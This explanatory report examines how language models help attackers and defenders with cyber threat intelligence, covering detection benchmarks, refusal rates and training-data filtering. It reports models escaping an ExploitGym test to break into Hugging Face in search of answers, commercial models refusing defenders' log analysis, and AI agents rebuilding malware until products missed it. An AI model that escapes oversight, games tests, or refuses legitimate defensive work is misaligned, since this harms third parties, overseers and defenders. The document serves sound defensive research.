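The ShinyHunters case is weaker evidence. Anthropic says the criminals appeared to scrape bug-bounty submissions while preparing attacks on specific companies. It does not say they gave the submissions to Claude, and the criminals could have read them themselves.

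All five cases involve software flaws, and none involves the part of a threat report that explains how to detect an attack. This matches the experiments so far, in which a proof of concept clearly helped two models write exploits but nobody tested detection advice. Attackers may find flaws more useful than detection advice, or their use of detection advice may be harder to see. According to the May edition, attackers most commonly use models for research and troubleshooting, as other people do, which could include many questions about published reports.

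### Evasion without a report

The clearest case of AI-assisted evasion is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, also known as Cozy Bear. The operation targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them in Ukraine. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, when one did, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. As far as Anthropic describes it, this evasion did not depend on a published report.

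The group therefore learned what to change from the products. Conti had paid people to do this kind of testing, whereas the Russian group had AI agents do much of it. A public detection rule might have saved the agents some attempts by showing why a product had raised an alert, but an attacker who can test repeatedly at little cost has less need for that explanation.

Anthropic warns that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past traditional detections faster than defenders can write them. The warning mainly concerns static detections, which recognize malware that defenders already know. Malware that a product doesn't flag in a test can still behave suspiciously on a victim's network, where an analyst or another product may notice it. Anthropic does not report how often the rebuilt versions went unnoticed on victims' networks. The agents also didn't keep the operation as a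 whole secret, since Anthropic discovered it and Microsoft had published an account of one of its methods in July.

The Chinese-speaking group in the table also studied a major security product directly and at length. It tested its findings in its own laboratory and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A vulnerability in a security product is different from a gap in what it detects, but the case still supports Elastic's argument that determined attackers will reverse-engineer products whether or not the vendor publishes its detection rules.

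### The attacks nobody notices

Observed attacks probably underrepresent evasion, because an attacker who evades detection is less likely to be observed. Suppose that attackers use AI in 100 intrusions, and that in 20 of them they get useful help with evasion from the model. If defenders notice 10 percent of those 20 and 60 percent of the other 80, investigators will have 2 cases with evasion help and 48 without. Evasion help would then appear in 4 percent of the cases they studied, although it occurred in 20 percent of the intrusions.

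The numbers are invented, but the problem affects every source, some more than others. Investigators who rely on victims' reports are fully exposed to it. An AI company is less exposed because it can see an attacker's requests even when no victim has raised an alarm, which is how Anthropic's investigators could watch the Russian group's agents rebuild malware. However, a company sees only what happens on its own service, and an attacker can run an open-weight model on a private machine. Prompt logs from attackers' computers can fill part of that gap if the software keeps logs and investigators obtain them.

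No documented attacker has given a model a detection rule. This is some evidence that the practice is uncommon, because Anthropic examined many sessions and reported attackers consulting other public material. It is much weaker evidence that the practice would not work.

### Trials with people

Anthropic also tries to estimate uplift, which it defines as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. It considers the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Investigators can't observe the same attacker working without AI, so they have to judge how much harm the attacker would have caused. This comparison also differs from the one used here so far, because an attacker who lost access to Claude could still use another model, which might do nearly as well.

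Before releasing Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest open-weight model, Meta ran an early controlled trial comparing how well people could hack with and without the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the trial, which used 62 volunteers from inside the company. Half had experience in offensive security and half were novices. They first worked on a hacking challenge with internet access but no language model, then on a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama. Neither the experts nor the novices completed significantly more of the attack with the model.

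The volunteers could read public reports and guides in both stages, so the trial compared the model with a realistic alternative. But everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have improved the second result, and any difference in difficulty between the challenges would also have affected it. With 31 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The model is also far behind current ones, which can carry out many steps on their own instead of just advising a person. The trial's design is a useful example, but its result does not show how much attackers gain from AI at the end of 2026.

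The trial did not measure evasion, which is a common omission. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) used more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks to identify which stages of an attack evaluators should test. The company noted that existing evaluations often overlooked evasion and persistence (keeping access to a network over time). Many tests, including CyberDualEval, count a success when an exploit works. To measure evasion, evaluators also need a network with working detection software, realistic everyday activity for the attack to blend into, and a way to decide whether an analyst would have acted on an alert. The cases from 2026 show that AI can help attackers adapt malware to particular products, but they provide no success rate that could replace such a test.

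### Tracing what a model knows

Even a clear case of evasion would not show where the model's knowledge came from. Suppose investigators find that an attacker's agent changed a program so that a public detection rule no longer matched it. The agent could have made that change for any of the reasons in the table.

| Possible source | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The attacker supplied the rule | The prompt log or the agent's instruction files |
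| A search tool found it | The log of searches and fetched pages |
| The agent tried changes until the alerts stopped | The log of tests against a security product |
| The model trained on threat reports and rules | Comparison with a model that did not |
| The model trained on code, such as free attack tools | Comparison with a model that did not |

Investigators who have only the finished program can't distinguish between these explanations. Cisco Talos concedes in *Spy vs spy* that most of the benefits attackers get from AI are impossible to determine from finished malware. Sometimes the style of the code suggests that a model wrote it. In its May edition, Google attributed part of an exploit to AI because the code contained textbook-like explanations and a made-up severity score. Such clues don't show which documents the model learned from.

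Captured servers can reveal more. CyberInsider reports that Google found one with folders that included instructions for AI agents and a file whose name suggested it stored knowledge. If such a file contained passages from a threat report, it would show that the attacker had supplied them. Attackers also use ready-made attack systems. Markovic lists several open-source ones, including one that the FBI says attackers have used since at least August against organizations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. When an agent in such a system does something clever, it may be following an instruction written by the system's developers, rather than drawing on the attacker's ideas or the model's training.

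With complete logs, investigators could check the first three explanations. Training is harder to check because it leaves no record in the conversation. A developer could search the training data for the rule, but finding it would show only that the model might have learned from that text. The model might also have learned the same lesson from hundreds of others. The best clue would be a detail that appears in only one document, such as an unusual mistake, but a general skill leaves no clue of that kind.

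The French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. Nobody had documented the flaw, so Claude can't have learned the exploit from a public write-up of it. But many people have written about similar flaws in web software, and Claude could have applied what it learned from them.

### A study that would separate the sources

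The experiment proposed earlier, which compares copies of a model trained with and without threat reports or detection rules, would cover only part of the table. To cover the rest, researchers would have to add a copy trained without attack code and vary what each copy can read during the attack, by giving it no documents, a search tool, or a relevant report. They would also have to limit how often each copy could test its work against the detection software, since unlimited trial and error could hide differences in knowledge.

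If the copy trained without threat reports did worse only when it was given no documents, training on reports would mainly save an attacker a search. If it did worse even when given the relevant report, the other copies would have learned something from many reports that a model can't get by reading one.

Such a study could need thousands of attempts. In the invented example near the start, training on a report raised the success rate from 10 to 25 percent when the attacker did not supply the report, and from 40 to 42 percent when the attacker did. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the first difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 100 attempts with each model. To detect the second, they would need about 9,500. AI agents could make that many attempts but human volunteers could not, so a trial with volunteers would probably miss a small benefit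 to people who already have the report.

A cheaper study would use one existing model and no new training. Researchers could test how often the model evades detection rules published shortly before its training cutoff and how often it evades rules published shortly after, without showing it either set. If it evaded the older rules more often, training would be a likely explanation. The two sets would have to cover similar behavior, though, because newer rules may be better, and a model can learn about a behavior long before anyone publishes a rule for it.

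## What do defenders gain when models know this material?

Defenders also give threat reports to language models, mostly to speed up work they already do by hand. Researchers have tested this use more directly than they have tested evasion. In one benchmark, they removed the reports to see how much worse the models did.

### What a report makes possible

Vasan and colleagues point out that attackers often use the same methods on many victims, but that each victim sees only its own intrusion. A published report lets other organizations prepare for an attack they have not seen. Such reports are fairly scarce. Vasan and colleagues cite figures showing that 67 percent of security vendors analyzed threats but only 17 percent shared what they found.

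The most direct use of a report is to write a detection rule from it. Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026), in *Sigma-Hunter*, explain that this takes time because an analyst has to work out which logs would show the intruders' actions, which fields to check, and how to exclude harmless activity that looks similar. Reports rarely specify these details, even when they describe what the intruders did. Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues (2026), in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection*, call this step a bottleneck and cite an earlier study that found public Sigma rules for only 60 of 193 attack patterns.

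Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues built AutoSigma to automate writing Sigma rules from reports. It picks out the techniques and other key details in a report, then fills gaps using ATT&CK and a public vulnerability database. It splits the attack into single steps and finds the most similar existing Sigma rule for each. A language model adapts that rule, and a second model gives feedback on the draft until it passes. Public rules therefore help here as context, even if the model never trained on them.

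Analysts can also run a new rule on old logs. Davaslioglu and Kompella recommend doing this before enabling a rule that a model drafted, because it shows how many false alarms the rule would raise. It may also uncover an intrusion that nobody noticed at the time.

Models are still unreliable at searching logs on their own. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), agents running on 11 models followed up unverified leads about an intrusion. On average, they found enough evidence for 44.3 percent of the attack actions that the logs could have revealed, and the records cited in their final reports supported only 25 percent. When the agents had only endpoint logs, average coverage fell only slightly, by 1.6 percentage points, but they missed different actions. They no longer properly supported 35.5 percent of the actions they had covered before, although the logs still contained the evidence.

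Defenders can also rehearse a known attack on their own systems. Choi and colleagues argue that they need to keep doing this with the latest techniques, and that rehearsals are most effective when fully automated. But public catalogs describe attacks much better than they describe the systems attacked. *AutoSUT* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) reports that every active technique in ATT&CK's business section names a platform, such as Windows, but 97.6 percent of the software entries give no version. When Barbieri and colleagues kept everything the catalog specified and varied the rest, they got several different test systems that fitted the same campaign. A company rehearsing on its own network already has its environment, but someone building a laboratory to compare security products has to invent much of it, and those choices can affect which product looks better.

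Reports also help train analysts, but there is less evidence on what models add. Davaslioglu and Kompella taught their models to explain rules and suggest what to investigate next, which could help a beginner. But they scored only the rules the models wrote and did not test whether anyone learned from the explanations.

### A small model trained on public rules

Sigma-Hunter offers some evidence on what a model gains from training on detection rules. Davaslioglu and Kompella took 3,635 rules from the public Sigma collection and turned them into 7,663 examples, such as a request for a rule followed by the rule. They trained two small models on most of these examples and tested them on 188 requests based on rules they had held back.

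The version built on Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, scored 8.17 overall. The same model without the extra training scored 4.61, and the best general-purpose model in the comparison scored 7.88. A small model that an organization can run on a disconnected network could therefore roughly match a larger general one on this task. Some general models wrote correctly formatted rules that were poor at identifying the attack.

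The test was easier than writing a rule from a report, because each request described the threat and gave the intended log source, the field names and some of the values to look for, all taken from the original rule. A language model judged the quality of the detection logic, so a high score does not mean that a rule caught anything. The held-back rules are also public, so any of the models may have been pretrained on them.

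### CTI-REALM

Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to the real job. It draws on 37 public reports and detection references from Microsoft, Datadog, Palo Alto Networks and Splunk. Working from these sources, the researchers attacked real machines and cloud services in an isolated environment and recorded the resulting logs. The logs cover one to three days and include ordinary activity as well as the attacks.

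An AI agent then receives a description of the behavior to detect. It can look up reports, ATT&CK entries and existing Sigma rules, see which logs are available, and search them. It has to submit a Sigma rule and a working query in KQL, Microsoft's language for searching logs. Chakraborty and colleagues score the result and some of the intermediate steps.

| What the score covers | Share of total |
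|---|---|
| Finding a relevant report and explaining why it is relevant | 12.5% |
| Identifying the ATT&CK techniques | 7.5% |
| Finding the right logs | 10% |
| Running at least two successful queries | 5% |
| Quality of the finished detection | 65% |

For the last row, the researchers check whether the records returned by the query belong to the attack. Another model, GPT-5 mini, reads the Sigma rule without running it and judges whether it is correct and specific enough. The Inspect Evals page *CTI-REALM*, which documents the public version of the benchmark, compares these judgments with human ones on 20 tasks. The model and the humans agreed well on the quality of Sigma rules (a correlation of 0.87) but less well on the use of reports (0.48).

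Chakraborty and colleagues tested 16 configurations, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. On the full set of 50 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.637 out of 1, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.624. OpenAI's best result was 0.572, for GPT-5 with medium reasoning, and its o4-mini came last at 0.360. For the finished detection alone, Opus 4.6 earned about 57 percent of the available points.

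The average score across all configurations was 0.585 on the 25 Linux tasks and 0.517 on the 17 tasks involving Azure Kubernetes Service, which runs software in isolated containers. It was 0.282 on the eight tasks involving Microsoft's wider Azure cloud. All eight were complex attacks that left traces in several kinds of logs, while many Linux tasks consisted of a single step. The lower score on these eight tasks may reflect the complexity of the attacks more than the platform.

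Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* announcement adds a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that the top three scores, all for Claude models, range from 0.624 to 0.685, so Mythos Preview must have scored 0.685. Microsoft calls this a substantial improvement, but the model's 0.048 lead over Opus 4.6 on 50 tasks could be due to chance. Microsoft recommends that a person review any rule before an organization relies on it.

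These scores probably overstate how well the rules would work against a new attack. Agents can examine the same logs that the researchers later use to score their queries, so a query that fits the recorded attack too closely would still score well, even though it might miss a slightly different version. The analysts in Teuwen and colleagues' workshops also had trouble writing rules that worked beyond the samples they could see.

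### What happened without the reports

Chakraborty and colleagues repeated 25 of the tasks with five of the models, this time without the tools for finding and reading reports. This test comes closest to measuring how much a published report helps a defender who uses a model. The table gives total scores, and its last column shows the drop in the quality of the finished detection, which is scored separately from 0 to 1.

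| Model | Total with reports | Total without reports | Drop in detection quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.613 | 0.536 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.612 | 0.462 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 0.545 | 0.412 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.533 | 0.455 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.482 | 0.364 | 0.04 |

Without the reports, total scores fell by 0.077 to 0.150, mostly because an agent that can't look up reports gets no points for finding a relevant one. Those missing points account for about 0.11 of the 0.15 that Opus 4.5 lost. The finished detections got only slightly worse, by 0.04 on average. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that reports are "essential for producing high-quality detections", which is more than these numbers support. With so few tasks, any one model's drop could be due to chance, but the fact that no model did better without the reports is more persuasive evidence that they help.

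All five models identified ATT&CK techniques more accurately without the reports, apparently because they compensated by consulting the catalog more often.

The agents still had much of the information a report provides, so the experiment does not show that reports are nearly worthless to defenders. The task told the agents what behavior to look for. A real defender may learn from a report that attackers are using a method at all, and without it might never think to write the rule. The agents could also search the catalog and existing public rules, which analysts had built partly from earlier reports. The models may also have trained on some of the 37 sources, since all of them were public.

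The experiment also cannot show how much training on reports helps defenders. To measure that, researchers would have to run CTI-REALM on two models that differed only in whether they had trained on reports, using tasks that supplied the logs without naming the behavior.

The study also suggests that advice on how to do the work can help as much as information about the attack. Chakraborty and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a short human-written guide with a workflow, tips on the tools and examples of common patterns. Its total score rose from 0.371 to 0.432, closing a third of the gap to GPT-5 with medium reasoning. It identified ATT&CK techniques twice as well, and the quality of its detections rose from 0.29 to 0.35. That gain is about as large as the biggest losses in the experiment without reports, although this model was weaker and had more room to improve.

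### When a model refuses

A model that knows a lot about attacks is no use to a defender if its developer's safeguards block the request. Safeguards blocked defenders' requests during an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of software flaws described earlier, when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the attack lasted from July 9 to 13, and the models were looking for answers to the test.

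Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected an intrusion, but the company did not yet know who was behind it. It wanted models to reconstruct what the attacker had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading commercial models. This required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, citing a later technical report in which Hugging Face wrote that they "refused a large part of that work".

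Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would normally take. Running the model in-house also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the logs from going to an outside company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

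Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco Talos, goes further, arguing that attackers can pick models that don't refuse, while refusals take time from defenders when they most need it. He says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face didn't mention a delay in its disclosure or say how long the switch took, so any time lost is unknown. Any delay was probably shorter than it would be for most organizations, as Bianco acknowledges, because Hugging Face works with open-weight models every day.

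Refusals are easier to measure than their consequences. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which American college students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the requests, a figure that includes answers too vague to be useful. The rate depended heavily on the task.

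| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analyzing logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words common in attacks, such as "exploit", compared with 11.2 percent of other requests. They also refused 21.8 percent of requests that explained the work was authorized, but only 13.7 percent of the same requests after Campbell and colleagues reworded them to leave out the explanation. A model can't easily check a claim of authorization, and an attacker can make the same claim.

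These models are now old, but closed models from 2026 also refused many safe requests in CyberDualEval. The 2024 models never refused log analysis in the competition, but Hugging Face's experience suggests that this task can now trigger safeguards when the logs are full of attack code.

A provider can reduce refusals without retraining the model, by adjusting its safeguards or giving trusted defenders fewer restrictions, but these changes won't make a model useful if it never learned about attacks. Hugging Face supplied the logs itself, but GLM-5.2 still had to interpret them. The incident doesn't show how well a model with less security knowledge would have done.

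### Who gains more?

Attackers have to evade detection at every step of an attack. The common argument that they have the advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defenders have to stop every attack, is roughly true of getting into a network, but it doesn't settle whether published detection advice favors attackers.

The claim that attackers can use unrestricted models has better support, since open-weight models refused almost nothing in CyberDualEval. But defenders can download the same models, as Hugging Face did, so their disadvantage comes partly from a lack of preparation. It also comes partly from their organizations' rules, which may restrict which models staff can use and what data those models can receive. Attackers who prefer the leading commercial services still face refusals and can lose their accounts.

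Defenders' greatest potential advantage is scale, because thousands of organizations can use one published rule. None of these studies counted how many organizations install a new rule, how soon they do it, or how many intrusions it stops. To see why this matters, suppose a group attacks 100 organizations that wouldn't notice the intrusion without a certain rule, and the rule catches 60 percent of attacks where it is installed. It catches 3 attacks if 5 of the organizations have installed it and 30 if 50 have. Suppose publishing the rule also helps the group get past 10 other organizations that would otherwise have caught it. Publication then reduces the total number of unnoticed intrusions only if more than a sixth of the 100 organizations install the rule.

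Language models could change both sides of this calculation, by helping more defenders adapt and install a rule quickly or by helping the group get past more than 10 organizations. CTI-REALM measures part of the benefit to defenders by testing whether a model can write a working detection. But writing the rule is only one cause of delay, because an organization also has to collect the right logs, test the rule on them, and have someone respond to its alerts. In Vasan and colleagues' survey, only 3 of 18 practitioners used language models to produce threat intelligence. When the researchers tried three models from 2026 on this work, the models separated malicious traces from noise better than fixed rules did. However, they found only a fraction of the malicious traces in the evidence, so an expert still had to check the results.

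It would be misleading to compare the few points CTI-REALM's agents gained from reports with the much larger gains CyberDualEval's models made from proofs of concept, because a proof of concept supplies part of the finished exploit, and the CTI-REALM agents without reports already had a description of what to detect. A fair comparison would give one model the same report for two tasks, writing a detection rule and getting past a network's defenses, and measure how often it succeeded at each with and without the report.

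## Can this knowledge be kept out of a model, and would that help?

The same report can help one person write a detection rule and another evade it, and a developer can't know which of them will use a model. But the developer controls the training data, and researchers have shown that filtering it can keep some biological and medical knowledge out of a model. No published experiment seems to have tested this on threat reports or detection rules, so the case for filtering them depends on how well results from other fields apply to threat intelligence and on what attackers would do instead.

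### Filtering step by step

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most detailed experiments, an attempt to train models that lack knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The researchers used harmless knowledge, such as facts about viruses and laboratory techniques, as a stand-in for the dangerous kind.

The researchers first labeled the training corpus. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92 percent contained fewer than two of the terms and needed no further check. A small classifier then identified which of the rest were really about the unwanted topics. Because it processed so few documents, it used less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model.

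They then removed documents in two ways. The strict version dropped everything the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 percent of the mid-training documents. The milder version did the same for pretraining but had the classifier review the flagged mid-training documents, which reduced the share of mid-training documents removed to 5.0 percent. The classifier cleared nearly half of the mid-training documents it reviewed, which suggests that a keyword list alone removes a lot of harmless science.

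O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered data. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on the unwanted biology and with general knowledge tests. The models trained on filtered data did poorly on the biology questions but showed no loss on the general knowledge tests.

Finally, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of texts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about the unwanted topics, more than ten times as long as the other safeguards in the comparison.

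However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of what these models had trained on, and an attacker could use more. The MiST project trained a model of similar size on about three times as much security text in just over two hours. Security text had not been filtered out of that model's earlier training data, so the project doesn't show that training on its corpus would restore knowledge removed by filtering. But a small team can obtain the text and computing power to try.

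O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied with the request or found by a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, gave some protection against this. But none of the defenses they tested stopped attackers who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

### Filtering single words

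Removing whole documents is imprecise. A news story about a hospital's computer failure may contain two sentences on how intruders got in. Deleting the story loses everything else in it, while keeping it lets the model learn from those two sentences. Models can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

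Rathi and Radford therefore had a classifier label individual tokens. In one version, the model reads the flagged tokens but is not trained to predict them. The other version replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Their models had at most 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

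The researchers compared each filtered model with unfiltered models trained with less computation. With the placeholder version, the largest filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents filtered out, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects. Both kinds of filtering were more effective in larger models.

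The 7,000-fold figure describes how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured that difficulty for models of up to 1.03 billion weights by counting how many tokens of medical articles each one needed before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed about 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000, roughly the length of two novels, after token filtering.

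Glarou and Jaggi then added a second defense. They removed the most medical fifth of the corpus but kept some of the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make those documents less likely. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as after document filtering alone, with little damage to its general predictions. The smallest model needed only 3 times as many.

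Even 2 million tokens is not much text. The 350 threat reports that Mezzi and colleagues used in their tests, at about 3,000 words each, come to roughly 1.4 million tokens. But a model can learn the style and vocabulary of medical articles before it learns much medicine, so Glarou and Jaggi's count probably understates how much text it takes to recover usable knowledge. After about 16 million tokens, their model still did worse on medical questions than the one with only document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues measured recovery with test questions, which helps explain why filtering looks so much more durable in their study.

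### What carries over to security

Removing security text would take out little of a model's general training data. The two classifiers described earlier labeled 0.1 to 0.5 percent of a large web corpus as security, whereas Glarou and Jaggi cut a fifth of their corpus to remove medicine. But one classifier labeled more than five times as much text as the other. A developer could leave security text in by filtering too narrowly, or remove ordinary writing about computers by filtering too broadly.

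A filter that misses a small share of texts can still leave many descriptions of a common method. In the earlier example of one report and its copies, the training data contained the report's exact wording 16 times and the general method of attack 316 times. If a filter caught 95 percent of these texts, about one copy of the wording would remain, but so would about 16 descriptions of the method. Filtering is therefore better at removing details specific to one report than information shared by hundreds of reports, and a general skill at evasion would depend more on the shared information.

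In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a different approach, called GRAM, on cybersecurity and other sensitive domains. They kept the sensitive text in the corpus but tried to confine what the model learned from it. Each layer of their model has a large shared part and several small modules, one for each sensitive domain. The cybersecurity module always learns from cybersecurity text, while the shared part learns from it only about half the time. The developer can later switch off the module, which removes much of the specialized knowledge.

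The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens from each of four domains, including virology, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language. With a domain's module switched off, GRAM predicted text from that domain about as poorly as models that had never trained on it. One training run produced all the combinations, with a fifth of the computation needed to train the five filtered models. Fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens also restored much less of the removed knowledge than it did after unlearning, which changes a finished model's weights to suppress chosen knowledge. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text or computing power could partly recover the knowledge, as with filtered models.

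The cybersecurity text consisted of academic papers from arXiv on operating systems, networking, security and cryptography. A paper on encryption is very different from a threat report. Roland and colleagues also measured only how well the models predicted text. Their result shows that a developer can separate one kind of security writing from general text, but it doesn't show that a model without the module would be worse at evasion.

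One of their findings could matter more for threat reports, because security text is so hard to label. They removed half the labels from the training data and scored how well each model predicted a domain's text. A score of 0.60 means that a model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through training. Filtering left a score of 0.85 on the domains it was supposed to remove, because the unlabeled half stayed in the corpus, while GRAM scored 0.60. Roland and colleagues suspect that a module that has specialized in a domain also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabeled text. But these models had only 400 million weights, and a model that scores 0.60 has still learned a good deal.

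GRAM could also greatly reduce the training needed for the experiment proposed earlier. With one module for threat reports and another for detection rules, researchers could get four versions of the same model from a single training run and compare how often each evades detection. The comparison would be imperfect because the shared part of the model also learns from some of the restricted text. Researchers could reduce this problem by letting the shared part learn from less of that text, but the model would then perform somewhat worse overall.

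### Marking text instead of deleting it

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) keep the hazardous text in the training data and teach the model when not to use it. Their method, Token Inoculation, starts with an existing model and trains it further on text that has a special marker before hazardous sentences. They then train the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them otherwise. The provider never inserts the marker in normal use, so the model refuses.

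The table shows how this worked for biology on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion weights. A good method lowers the first score and keeps the second high.

| Method | Correct on hazardous biology | Correct on general biology, virology and other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Unlearning (the best of the methods tested) | 22.9% | 72.7% |
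| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Ordinary refusal training suppressed the hazardous answers most but also made the model refuse many harmless questions. Token Inoculation kept far more of the harmless knowledge, but it leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights. When the researchers supplied the marker where only the provider can put it, the model again answered about 80 percent of the hazardous questions correctly. Lee and colleagues intend the method for closed models because anyone with the weights could extract the knowledge.

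Token Inoculation had to be adapted for cybersecurity. In biology, general encyclopedia text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge. Cybersecurity also required 4,173 documents of other security text and almost 3,000 harmless security questions, because benign and hazardous security knowledge are so closely related that the model would otherwise refuse too much. With these additions, the method again gave a better balance than the alternatives over the range it covered.

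Their scoring method marks a sentence as practical attack knowledge partly by the terms it contains. These include standard C functions and the names of processor parts, which many programmers use every day, and CVE numbers and words such as "backdoor", which many threat reports contain. A sentence's full score also depends on its meaning, but a report that warns defenders about a backdoor could still look a lot like material for attackers.

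### What Anthropic tried

Developers have had more success removing knowledge of weapons than of hacking. Anthropic researchers showed in 2025 that filtering is highly effective at removing knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as Roland and colleagues note. The clearest public statement on cybersecurity from a leading developer came in April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. A week earlier, it had limited the release of the more capable Mythos Preview because of that model's cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic said that while training Opus 4.7 it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", but did not say whether those efforts included filtering.

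The model's system card, a report on its tests, gives an idea of the result. The table uses figures from the card, as reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security contest puzzles (Cybench) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Known flaws in real software (CyberGym) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Full exploits for the Firefox browser | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

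Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, but its security scores were almost the same. Anthropic's efforts to reduce its cyber capabilities could explain this. However, Cybench had little room left for improvement, and Opus 4.7 was about twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to get partway to a Firefox exploit (45.2 versus 22.8 percent). To measure the effect of those efforts, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without them. None of these tests measures evasion.

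There is also a small sign that public security writing remained in Opus 4.7. It recalled a few secret strings from contest puzzles, so its training data very likely contained published solutions.

When it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic combined the model's reduced ability with safeguards that block prohibited or high-risk security requests. It also invited security professionals to apply for fewer restrictions through a Cyber Verification Program. According to thezvi, the safeguards sort requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual-use requests, and ordinary dual-use requests, and allow only the last group by default.

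Results from later models suggest that training a model's behavior can make it less helpful to attackers without making it less helpful to defenders. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) published results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, tested without the company's extra safeguards. It refused 84.3 percent of attempts at 61 harmful coding tasks related to security, compared with 66.6 percent for its predecessor. It also helped with 98.9 percent of attempts at 61 sensitive but permitted tasks, up from 88.7 percent. Filtering could not have made this distinction, because the harmful and permitted tasks draw on much of the same knowledge. But the model still did not refuse about one in six harmful attempts, and such training offers little protection once the weights are public.

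### Vulnerability records and ordinary code

A 2023 proposal would exclude vulnerability records and exploits from training data. Much of this material would be easy to find because it sits in well-known databases and carries standard identifiers. Excluding it might also work to some extent, since it could lower models' scores on tests about vulnerabilities. Those tests accounted for about three quarters of the gains when Yu et al. and Suryanto et al. trained models on more security text.

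But the excluded material would have little to do with evasion, because a record of a software flaw rarely explains what a detection rule looks for. The exclusion would also hurt defenders, who need to know which flaws affect their systems and how serious they are. And a model would keep much of its ability to find new flaws, because it can learn that from ordinary code and programmers' fixes. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's investigation used Claude to exploit a WordPress flaw that nobody had documented.

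This overlap with programming is the hardest problem for any security filter. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that it did not specifically train the model for security tasks and that any such skill "likely reflects general capability gains". If so, a developer could make a model much worse at hacking only by making it worse at programming, which a company that sells a coding assistant is unlikely to do. Anthropic did not test this explanation by training a model on less security text.

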